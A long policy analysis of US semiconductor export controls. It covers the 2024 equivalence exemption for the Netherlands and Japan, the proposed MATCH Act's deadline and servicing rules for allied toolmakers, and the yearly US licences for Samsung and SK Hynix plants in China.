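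When the United States issued new controls in December 2024, China retaliated against the United States by banning sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers and tightening controls on graphite (Holland & Knight, 2024). China later restricted minerals to Japan, but CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* links those measures to a wider foreign-policy dispute rather than to chip controls. The specific retaliation Toyota feared does not appear to have happened, though the fear may have made Tokyo more cautious about what it agreed to.

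### The equivalence exemption as a bargain

On 2 December 2024, the United States published a rule that gave it the legal power it had lacked in 2018. Under the rule, a single chip made with American tools could bring a whole machine under US authority. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* observed that the United States could conceivably use the rule to control every chipmaking tool in the world.

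The rule then exempted most of the partners that mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set out two ways to qualify. A country could be on a list of 33, which included Japan and the Netherlands, or it could have "equivalent" controls, meaning it put the same tools on its own control list and applied the same licence review policy as the United States. The table shows how the exemption worked for the most advanced tools, which the rule restricted for the whole of China.

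| Who ships an advanced tool to China, and from where | Did the new rule require a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Dutch company, from the Netherlands | No |
| Dutch company, from a plant in Malaysia | Yes, unless Malaysia adopted equivalent controls |
| South Korean company, from South Korea | Yes, unless South Korea adopted equivalent controls |
| Chinese-owned company, from the Netherlands | Yes |

The exemption lifted only the new requirements. A Dutch machine with enough controlled American content still needed a US licence under the older de minimis rule.

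The listed countries did not have to match American controls to stay exempt. The bureau justified the list by saying that their governments belonged to international export-control regimes and "have the authority to control" the tools in question. This does not explain why the bureau left out South Korea, which was in the July draft and, according to Allen and Goldston, could also control these tools under its own law. Unlike Japan and the Netherlands, South Korea had not done so. In practice, the bureau seems to have rewarded those two countries for controls they had already adopted, though it also listed many countries, such as Iceland, that make few chipmaking tools.

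The Dutch and Japanese governments benefited mainly by keeping the final say over exports from their own territory. Their companies avoided a second licence application and had one less reason to move abroad. ASML had threatened early in 2024 to expand outside the Netherlands, but the new rule would cover advanced tools that it shipped to China from a country without an exemption. In return, the two governments restricted valuable exports in their own names and accepted the risk of Chinese retaliation. The United States got controls that Dutch and Japanese officials would enforce, which would have been hard for it to do from abroad.

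CSIS suggested that South Korea might prefer to stay outside the bargain. If Seoul left its companies under the American rule, it could blame Washington for the restrictions, whereas adopting its own controls could lead Beijing to blame Seoul.

Each side could check only part of what the other did. Control lists are public, so American officials could see which tools the Netherlands and Japan had covered, but licensing decisions are harder to observe. The Dutch foreign ministry published a database of licences, which Reuters used to confirm that ASML's EUV licence had lapsed, but a review policy leaves room for judgement in every case. Trade statistics show how much equipment reached China but not which plant installed it. The partners could read the exemption in the regulations but had no assurance that it would last. The December rule took effect three days before it appeared in the Federal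 Register and nearly two months before public comments were due. Washington could have removed a country from the exemption just as quickly.

The penalty for loosening export controls depended on how a country had qualified for its exemption. A country that qualified by having equivalent controls would lose the exemption if it dropped a tool from its control list or loosened its review policy. A country that the United States had listed as exempt would keep its exemption until American officials removed it. They had reason to hesitate, because removal would anger a government whose customs officers they needed. If the United States broke the bargain, the partner could relax its own controls, but its companies would then face US licensing. The United States formally had the stronger position, though it relied on foreign companies to obey its rule.

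The list was still in US regulations in early 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*.

### Threat or negotiation

Some of this history supports the view that unilateral US action moved hesitant partners. The January 2023 understanding came less than four months after the United States imposed its own controls. In September 2024, about seven weeks after the threat became public, the Dutch government extended its licensing of DUV machines. In January 2025, six weeks after the December rule, it announced controls on more measuring and testing equipment. Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof said that month that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

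Others attribute the 2023 alignment mainly to negotiation. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, cites persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and a clear security case, helped by goodwill from joint sanctions on Russia. Kilcrease had argued for this approach in 2023 and so had a stake in its success. But the EUV case supports the argument, because the Netherlands held back ASML's most advanced machine in 2019, when Washington had no legal means of stopping the sale.

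The October 2022 controls probably sped up Dutch and Japanese restrictions, mainly because the United States accepted losses for its own companies before asking others to do the same. The evidence that the 2024 threat had a similar effect is weaker. The Dutch DUV rule came after news that the Netherlands would probably be exempt, and Dutch officials had been discussing tighter controls with Washington for months. The threat may have hurried them, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The threat also failed to win full alignment on servicing. In September 2024 the Dutch were planning only "some" servicing restrictions, and Washington was still asking Japan to restrict servicing.

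There is also little evidence of lasting resentment. The complaints from 2024 came mostly from unnamed officials, and Schoof said the two countries "are aligned" on China in the same interview where he described the American pressure. An exemption came before any penalty, which may have limited the damage.

The disagreement over older machines outlasted the Biden administration. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, objected to ASML's plan to ship more DUV machines to China as soon as that autumn (Bloomberg Government, *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns*, 2026). The MATCH Act would replace this open-ended bargaining with a deadline.

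## The MATCH Act: a deadline for partners to copy US controls

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would give partners a fixed period to copy American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to impose those restrictions on their companies. The Biden administration made a similar threat in 2024 but could choose whether to carry it out. The act would take most of that choice away from the president.

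### Status in December 2026

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. Four senators, including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, introduced a Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Baumgartner's bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to American Compass, a conservative policy group that supports the bill.

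Supporters then tried to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July, senior senators had included it and two bills on AI chips in a package of agreed changes to the Senate's version, according to a news item on a sponsor's website (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Trump administration had not yet taken a public position on any of the three.

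Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle among committee chairs. He first signalled support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defence bill, and its text was due within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

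According to Faisal, the negotiated terms would give partners 150 days to align their controls and require companies such as ASML to get US permission to service restricted tools in China, work that an earlier draft banned outright. The published House versions show how the rest of the mechanism would work, though negotiators may have changed parts of it.

### What partners would have to copy

American officials would draw up two lists under both the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), and the softer text Baumgartner offered in committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

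The equipment list would cover tools and components that China and a few other adversaries cannot make in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's. Partners would have to restrict these for all of China. The plant list would cover Chinese plants that make advanced chips, as well as the plants of Chinese toolmakers and of certain chipmakers already under US restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* identifies these chipmakers as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC.

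Partners would have to restrict almost all products for the listed plants. The House texts cover any foreign product with more than zero percent controlled American content, so the usual 25 percent threshold would no longer apply. They also cover a product with no American parts if it contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, as nearly all modern machines do.

Partners would also have to license servicing at those plants. The definition of servicing covers installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote maintenance advice. But both House texts exempt existing plants in China that a foreign company owns and operates, an exemption that matters most to South Korea.

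Baumgartner's substitute gave partners more time and their companies a little more room.

| Term | Bill as introduced, 2 April | Committee substitute, 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| First review of equipment and plants | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Deadline for partners | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial |
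| Servicing at listed plants | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| DUV lithography | All immersion machines | Machines that meet certain US control-list entries |
| Huawei and Hua Hong | Named as restricted firms | Not named |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

DUV lithography prints chip patterns with deep ultraviolet light and is one generation older than EUV. Chinese foundries cannot buy EUV machines, so they depend on immersion machines, the most capable type of DUV. The substitute no longer names immersion machines, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment removed a blanket ban on one kind of etching tool and left the core proposals intact. A Huawei plant would also remain on the plant list if it made advanced chips.

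The softer servicing rule is ambiguous. The substitute does not require officials to refuse servicing licences, but they must certify each year that they review those applications "under the same standard". Since the preceding clause concerns a presumption of denial for exports, a strict administration could apply that presumption to servicing too.

ChinaTalk calls the House and Senate bills identical in substance, which does not fit the substitute's 240-day deadline. American Compass describes the version in the Senate's defence bill as stronger than the one that passed the House committee. The terms Faisal reports look like a compromise that combines the original 150-day deadline with a servicing rule close to the substitute's.

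### The deadline and the penalty

Under the substitute, the Commerce and State Departments would open talks with partners as soon as the bill became law. After 120 days they would tell Congress how the talks were going and what further incentives partners might need. By day 240 they would have to certify that every "allied supplier country" had matched US controls, or name those that had not. They could extend the deadline once, but only if a partner was taking verifiable steps and the United States had acted to stop Chinese firms from stockpiling.

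An allied supplier country is any non-adversary country that makes listed equipment or components. That probably includes Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. Washington could therefore reach agreement with the Netherlands and Japan and still be unable to certify.

Without that certification, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on exports from the countries it had named. It could claim authority over their machines directly, or restrict the American components inside them. It could also withdraw exemptions, such as the equivalence exemption the Netherlands and Japan received in 2024. The bureau would then write to the chief executives of the companies concerned, setting out their obligations and the penalties for breaking them.

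The substitute limits the new export controls to the countries on the list but sets no such limit on the servicing rule. If Japan matched US controls and the Netherlands did not, Tokyo Electron's engineers would apparently need American licences as well, until US officials released Japan. The drafters may not have intended this, but it would give partners that had complied a reason to press the others to do the same.

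A partner that complied late could get relief, but the wording favours the United States. US officials "may" lift their controls once a country has matched them, but "shall" reimpose them within 60 days of concluding that the country has weakened its rules. Weakening includes the way a government handles licence applications, so the Netherlands could keep an identical law and still face the US controls again if it approved too many sales.

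The MATCH Act would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk's argument that it would make US controls almost immutable seems too strong. The Commerce Department could still keep similar rules in force under its general powers.

In June, Baumgartner proposed a gentler version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It kept the 240-day deadline but required US officials to consult partners when they drew up the lists. Officials could also submit their certifications to Congress confidentially, which a partner worried about Chinese retaliation might welcome.

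### A spare part for a Dutch machine

Suppose SMIC lawfully bought an immersion DUV machine from ASML in 2021 and now uses it to make advanced chips. In 2028 the module that positions the wafer fails. ASML makes the replacement in the Netherlands with no American parts, but it contains a control chip from a Taiwanese foundry that uses American tools.

Under the rules ChinaTalk describes, ASML may still service such a machine, even if it could no longer sell SMIC a new one. It would need a Dutch licence for the module only if the Netherlands controlled that part. An American toolmaker could not send anyone to repair its own machine in the same plant.

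What would happen under the House substitute depends on the Dutch government:

1. If the Netherlands had matched US controls, ASML would apply to The Hague for a licence to ship the module, and Dutch officials would start from a presumption of refusal. ASML would also need a Dutch licence for the engineer's work.
2. If the Netherlands had not matched them, US rules would prohibit ASML from shipping the module, because of the chip inside it. The engineer would need an American licence to work on the machine.

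In the second case ASML could obey Dutch law and still break American law. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and the loss of American technology among the possible penalties. ASML could hardly risk losing that technology, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California for ASML's machines.

The example also suggests that the concession on servicing may help less than it appears to. With an American licence, ASML's engineer could recalibrate the machine or update its software, but could not fit a new module that ASML was not allowed to send. Unless the final text also relaxes the rules on parts, any fault that requires a new part could put the machine out of use.

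SMIC could get around this by stocking up on modules before the deadline, as Chinese firms did with whole machines in 2023. It could also try an unauthorised supplier. The House text would exempt the same machine if it were in a plant that Samsung already owned and ran in China.

### What the sponsors want to fix

American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service equipment in China's advanced plants, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still are. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, calls this kind of difference "the allied gap" in export controls. The bill's supporters object to it on security and fairness grounds.

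The security argument rests on how much maintenance these machines need. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese plants to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Some experts it cites think the tools would all stop working within a year without this help. A servicing ban could therefore reduce China's existing output of advanced chips, while a ban on new sales only limits how much that output can grow.

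Supporters also point out that American firms gave up this business on the understanding that partners would follow. The House substitute reflects that grievance by barring the Commerce Secretary from using the extension in a way that would harm US companies' technological lead over companies from partner countries. This clause has little to do with China's military. ChinaTalk estimates that servicing tools in China alone accounts for up to 25 percent of a company's total income, which is the income at stake. That figure cannot be right for ASML at present, because its entire China business, including new machines, makes up about a fifth of its revenue.

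Years of American requests to its partners had not closed the servicing gap. The United States also has not substantively updated its own equipment controls since December 2024. Members of Congress who wanted tighter rules could no longer expect the administration or US partners to act unprompted.

This case seems to have broad appeal, with letters and sponsors from both sides of American politics. American Compass signed a letter to House leaders with Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backs the same three measures.

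### Doubts about the effect on China

The claim that Chinese plants would stop within a year is probably too strong. ChinaTalk points out that most of the field engineers who maintain these tools in China are Chinese, and that many work for local subcontractors. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left, Chinese chipmakers could hire these engineers.

Parts would be harder to replace than people. The laser light source in a DUV machine wears out, and ASML normally gets new ones from Cymer or from Gigaphoton, a Japanese company. ChinaTalk found the bill unclear on whether those two companies could keep supplying light sources for a machine that ASML was no longer allowed to service. The substitute bill seems to settle this for any country that misses the deadline, since it would prohibit almost all exports to the listed plants. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might eventually supply a replacement,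 and unauthorised makers of spare parts are common in the industry.

The effect would also differ by type of tool. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, though Chinese firms would struggle to make enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's quickly. Losing Japanese servicing might therefore mainly speed up a switch to Chinese suppliers. China has no comparable lithography machine. If the bill did serious damage to Chinese chipmaking, it would probably be because ASML's installed machines wore out without servicing, so Dutch cooperation matters more to Washington than any other partner's.

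ASML argues that the bill would backfire by speeding up China's own toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report in the trade paper Digitimes. The company has an obvious interest in saying so. China was trying to replace foreign tools long before this bill, and a servicing ban would add to the incentive created by earlier controls.

### Whether Washington could manage it

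The MATCH Act reportedly gives partners five months to copy US controls, but Japan took nine months and the Netherlands eleven to follow the US controls of October 2022. Even the substitute's maximum of 300 days would have been too short for the Dutch rules of 2023. Governments can act faster on a narrow change they have already discussed, as the Dutch did with DUV licensing in September 2024, but the bill would require much more than that.

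American officials would also have to negotiate with several countries at once while they compiled the lists and drafted the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security has already lost staff. If it took over licensing for foreign companies' servicing work, then at its 2025 pace each repair could wait about two months for permission. Some of those delays might suit Washington, since they would keep broken machines in Chinese plants out of production for longer. But a partner could reasonably doubt that the bureau would handle its companies' applications on time.

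How hard the Trump administration would push is also uncertain. It has loosened some controls on AI chips, and ChinaTalk expects it to enforce no more of the MATCH Act than it has to. The word "shall" in the bill limits the administration's discretion, but officials would still decide which plants to list, what counts as matching US controls and which servicing licences to grant.

ChinaTalk suggests a deadline set by Congress could help the administration with Beijing, because negotiators could say the matter was out of their hands. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described another law on China as useful in this way. The same excuse might work with partners, though it would be less convincing if officials then used their remaining discretion harshly.

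### The Dutch refusal and the cost to ASML

The Dutch government rejected the bill in November 2026. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that the government objected because of sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML. According to the Digitimes report, members of the Dutch parliament backed the government later that month, and some called for protective measures at the European level.

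In October the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). That figure is best read as a ceiling. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China, and $9 billion is 20 percent of $45 billion. Unless ASML's total revenue is well above $45 billion, the estimate covers almost all of its sales in China, including any machines for the foreign-owned plants that the House texts exempt.

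China's share of ASML's revenue has fallen from nearly half at the time of the 2024 threat. Dutch officials now have less of the company's business to protect, yet they object more openly than they did then, which suggests that they care about the principle as well as the money. The 2024 talks were private and ended in an exemption. A Dutch minister would find it much harder to present compliance with a public American law and its deadline as a national decision.

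Japan faces the same deadline, and Tokyo Electron would be among the companies most affected. Japan's position differs from the Dutch one in two ways. Chinese toolmakers are closer to replacing Tokyo Electron's products, so customers it loses may never return. Japanese manufacturers such as Toyota also depend on Chinese minerals.

China has so far directed its public complaints at Washington. When the Senate plan became known in July, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Liu did not specifically threaten the Netherlands or Japan. Beijing would have more reason to do so if either government adopted the restrictions itself.

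That gives partners a reason to hold out, the same one CSIS saw for South Korea in 2024: a government that refused could blame Washington. ASML would lose many of the same sales whether the Dutch government matched the American rules or let the deadline pass. But if it refused, the Dutch government would lose the right to decide on licences for its own companies, and any leniency or speed its officials could offer them.

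Some governments might prefer to refuse on those terms, which would leave the United States to enforce its restrictions without their help. Sponsors who want real alignment should worry about this more than they appear to. In the House text, only the 120-day report on incentives addresses this risk. ChinaTalk says the Senate's bill puts more emphasis on "positive incentives". Neither House version offers partners money, guaranteed sales or help against Chinese retaliation.

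### Whether the MATCH Act is coercion

The bill would be coercion by the definition applied to the other cases, and it is an unusually clear example because its text explicitly links the demand to the penalty. Other governments would have to change their export policies by a set date or face a penalty, and the bill includes a procedure for lifting the penalty from those that later comply. By contrast, Japan never stated a demand in 2019, and the American threat of 2024 became public through unnamed officials.

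ChinaTalk gives several reasons to judge the bill less harshly than that label might suggest. The United States has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments for years, so the deadline would hardly surprise them. Both have tacitly accepted some American authority over foreign tools, for example when Washington uses its rules to stop smuggling through third countries. And lost sales to China threaten particular companies rather than either country's security.

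These points bear on whether the coercion is justified, but a penalty is still coercive when it follows years of negotiation. The claim that the partners face no security threat would also be questionable, at least for Japan, if Beijing responded by withholding minerals.

A better defence is that a country may set conditions on the use of its own technology. If ASML puts an American laser in its machine, Washington has a fair claim to help decide where the laser goes. The claim is much weaker for a Dutch module whose only American connection is a tool in the Taiwanese plant that made its control chip. The MATCH Act treats both the same way, so this defence supports only part of the Act.

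Unlike Japan in 2019, the United States would at least be asking partners to accept limits that its own companies already bear. But the clause protecting the lead of US companies makes it harder to present the bill purely as a security measure. It also gives Dutch and Japanese officials grounds to suspect that "matching" will come to mean whatever keeps American toolmakers level with their competitors.

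## South Korean chip plants in China and US permission to supply them

Both House versions of the MATCH Act exempt existing foreign-owned chip plants in China, but those plants already depend on US permission under older rules. Samsung and SK Hynix run three such sites. Since October 2022, the United States has granted permission in three forms, and the latest lasts only a year.

### What the plants make

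Samsung's site in Xi'an makes NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off and goes into phones, PCs and data-centre storage drives. It produces about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND, according to 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. TrendForce put China's share of Samsung's NAND output at 30 to 35 percent in 2025.

SK Hynix makes DRAM, a computer's fast working memory, in Wuxi. It makes NAND in Dalian, at a plant it agreed in 2020 to buy from Intel for $9 billion. The Dalian plant is the only source of its own NAND for Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary (권 2026, *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*).

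NAND makers stack memory cells in layers, and adding layers lets them fit more data on each wafer at a lower cost. Each increase in layers requires better etching machines, many of which are American. A plant that can't get these machines can keep running, but its chips gradually become uncompetitive. If it also can't get spare parts, its output falls as machines fail.

### From a waiver to a yearly licence

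The controls of 7 October 2022 would have required suppliers to get licences for restricted tools bound for South Korean chip plants in China. Within a week, the Commerce Department told Samsung and SK Hynix that it would not apply the new rules to them for a year, according to KED Global, which got the terms from the companies and industry sources (Baek, 2022, *US suspends export control of Samsung, SK in China for 1 year*).

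In October 2023 the United States replaced the waiver with validated end-user status, a standing permission for a named plant to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. The programme dated from 2007 and already listed Samsung and SK Hynix, but a rule in the Federal Register (2023) greatly widened what they could receive. The rule set no end date and covered everything under US export rules that Samsung needed for NAND in Xi'an or that SK Hynix needed for DRAM in Wuxi, except EUV equipment and the parts, software and technology for it.

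Companies with this status had to use the goods for civilian purposes only, get US approval of their customers and file regular reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). These conditions also let Washington see who was buying the plants' chips, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

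The Trump administration withdrew the status less than two years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) took Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese units off the list from 31 December 2025. It also removed the Dalian plant, which was still listed under Intel's name although SK Hynix had finished buying it earlier that year, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The bureau did not invite public comment first or give a reason in the rule.

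The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), calling the status a "Biden-era loophole" that no American-owned plant had. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler objected in particular to loopholes that put US companies at a competitive disadvantage, an argument about industry as much as security.

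The bureau also announced in the release that it intended to license what existing plants needed to operate, but not expansions or technology upgrades. The rule contains no such assurance, so the companies could rely only on a statement of intent.

The bureau estimated that the change would bring 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, or about half an hour per application. The estimate did not include the time applicants would wait for a decision.

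In late December 2025 the bureau adopted a simpler method, giving Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026, according to The Star's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025). Cao (2025) reported in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* that TSMC received a similar licence for its Nanjing plant, allowing suppliers to ship without applying individually. However, the annual licences limit quantities, and the companies must reapply every year.

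By early December 2026 the first annual licences had less than a month left. SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence a month earlier, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). It had also asked for separate permission to install more equipment in Dalian. The Commerce Department had not granted this permission by 4 December, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026).

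### Why one year is too short

Upgrading a memory plant can take longer than an annual licence lasts, and Samsung's work in Xi'an is an example. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Advances Xi’an to 236-Layer NAND* (2026) describes the upgrade Samsung had just finished, and later reports give the company's plans for the next one.

| Date | Work in Xi'an | US licence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Samsung completes the move from 128 to 236 layers | 2026 | TrendForce |
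| May 2026 | Samsung is building cleanrooms for 286-layer chips | 2026 | TrendForce |
| December 2026 | Target of 5,000 wafers a month with 286 layers | 2026, in its last month | 凤凰网 |
| December 2027 | Target of 40,000 wafers a month with 286 layers | 2027 | 凤凰网 |

Samsung therefore expects to reach only an eighth of its target before the 2026 licence expires. It may have bought some of the remaining tools early, but the quantity limits restrict how far ahead it can buy.

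Economists call this kind of weakness a hold-up problem. Suppose an upgrade costs $1.5 billion, will be worth $2 billion when finished and is worth nothing half-done. Before work starts, the company would give up at most $500 million for permission, because giving up more would make the project a loss. Once it has spent $1 billion, it needs only another $500 million to get the full $2 billion, so it would give up as much as $1.5 billion. If the company needs its permission renewed at that point, the government can ask for three times as much as it could at the start. A licence covering the whole project would remove this second chance to bargain.

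Japan made a similar change in 2019, when it replaced three-year bulk licences for chip materials with individual ones. The American version is less restrictive in one respect, because a single licence covers a year's supplies.

US officials also have discretion over what counts as running a plant and what counts as upgrading it. Samsung says it is following US rules in Xi'an and is not expanding capacity. But the plant could produce more storage from the same number of wafers by moving from 236-layer chips to 286-layer chips, which have about a fifth more layers. SK Hynix has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian, up from 192 now, according to 권, even though the bureau had announced it did not intend to license upgrades.

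Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment for these upgrades Washington had approved. According to TrendForce, Samsung's validated end-user status had already allowed it to make NAND with more than 200 layers in China. Some of the permissions may therefore predate the new policy. Officials may also have made unpublished exceptions, which would give companies whose investments depend on them good reason to avoid quarrels with those officials.

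### The New York investment

In 2026 SK Hynix reportedly offered to build a NAND plant in the United States if Washington let it equip unused space in Dalian, China, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US*. The Dalian building dated from 2023, but a downturn in the memory market had left it partly empty.

Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two plants in Marcy, New York, and possibly $100 billion over time. Higher output in Dalian would help pay for them. According to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026), SK Hynix argued that filling an existing cleanroom was different from building a new facility, but Washington appeared to regard it as an expansion or upgrade.

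A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne gives the fullest account of the talks. Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August. At the first meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler seemed excited about the New York project and eager to find a solution. But in late October Kessler still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion. The department never formally refused the licence. SK Hynix also needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on outbound investment, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce to decide.

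Solidigm dropped the New York plan in early December. A spokesperson for the state's governor said it was unfortunate that the Trump administration "could not clear a path" for the investment. The missing licences were probably only one cause. One of Reuters' sources also blamed a slowdown in the NAND market, and SK Hynix had already shelved a plan to raise money by listing Solidigm's shares. The local county executive pointed out in China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) that a federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year.

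In these accounts, SK Hynix proposed exchanging investment for a renewed licence, and US officials did not accept in time. The accounts do not show Washington demanding investment or trade concessions for renewal. If the administration had mainly wanted factories in return for permission for Dalian, $45 billion should have been enough. Its conduct looks more like a security policy, perhaps combined with a wish to protect American chipmakers from rivals with better access to tools.

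Washington could still use the licences as leverage. Its officials were negotiating the licence that keeps SK Hynix's Dalian plant supplied while the administration was increasingly pressing the company to manufacture in the United States, and the company could see the connection without anyone stating it.

### What South Korea could withhold

American AI companies depend on South Korean memory at least as much as South Korean plants in China depend on American tools. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. *AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described that year's memory shortages as the worst in more than a decade and noted that a modern chip plant takes three to five years to build. Micron, the only large American producer, could not quickly replace the South Korean supply.

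Seoul could in principle slow its export approvals for memory, much as Japan did for chip materials. The accounts of the Dalian dispute mention no such threat. Slower approvals would cost South Korean firms sales to some of their most valuable customers during a boom. Washington could retaliate against the companies' plants in South Korea, which also use American tools. South Korea relies on the United States for its defence, which gives it another reason for caution.

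The companies can apply milder pressure without their government. Samsung told Reuters that its work in Xi'an would help meet demand from customers, including American ones. SK Hynix can also delay projects in the United States. On 1 December it said it had made no final decision on its US memory expansion, which reportedly includes a DRAM plant in Ohio (EconoTimes, *SK hynix Keeps Proposed Ohio DRAM Plant Decision Open as 2026 Ends*, 2026). It has a separate $4 billion project in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, which the United States may want even more than NAND.

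Even during a general memory shortage, this counter-leverage varies by product and changes quickly. South Korea's position is strongest in high-bandwidth memory, but the New York plants would have made NAND. NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times. SK Hynix's offer was therefore probably worth less to Washington in December than in August.

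### Effects on cooperation

In 2023 Kessler's predecessor, Alan Estevez, presented the permissions to supply the plants as part of a "close partnership" with South Korea, but in 2025 Kessler described them as a loophole. Both companies nevertheless continued to cooperate, and told Reuters in October 2026 that they were consulting the US government closely about their upgrades.

The South Korean complaint is that Washington wants the companies' investment but makes it harder to pay for. An industry official quoted by Nam called the situation a dilemma that SK Hynix would struggle to resolve alone. James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that the United States risks placing heavy commercial burdens on companies whose cooperation it needs. He notes that Global Times used the New York dispute to urge South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure.

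New York officials wanted the jobs, and Lutnick seemed to want the factory, but Kessler would not relax the controls to get it. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said that nothing would go ahead "without a green light from the White House". This disagreement among Americans makes it hard for South Korean companies to know whose assurances they can rely on.

Samsung and SK Hynix are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even as their access to Western tools becomes less predictable, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. They may be buying while they still can, as Chinese chipmakers did before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023. If so, short licences have brought forward some of the investment in China that Washington wants to limit.

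The restrictions may also have helped YMTC, a Chinese NAND maker already under US restrictions. Its share of the Chinese market rose from 28 percent in 2025 to 38.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Omdia figures cited by 凤凰网. Samsung's share fell from 36 to 33.5 percent and SK Hynix's from 20 to 17 percent. The Reuters report attributes these losses to regulatory barriers, but YMTC has also improved its products. It already makes small volumes of 294-layer chips, compared with the 240 layers that SK Hynix may make in Dalian. US officials can argue that advanced tools in Dalian would remain in China if relations collapsed, whoever owned the plant. That concern is reasonable, but it has to be weighed against the sales that South Korean companies lose to a Chinese competitor.

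## Threats over AI chips and the Greenland dispute

South Korean chipmakers need American permission to equip their plants in China, but many more partners depend on the United States for finished AI chips. European supercomputers rely entirely on processors from a few American companies, mostly Nvidia, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). Washington came close to rationing those chips in 2025, and President Trump later threatened to withhold them over digital taxes. The obvious way for Europe to respond is to restrict access to ASML, whose machines print the chips. Analysts raised the idea again in January 2026, when Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland.

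### The tier rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any country. The rule exempted 18 partners: ten EU members, Britain, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2025). About 20 countries, including China and Russia, could not buy the chips at all.

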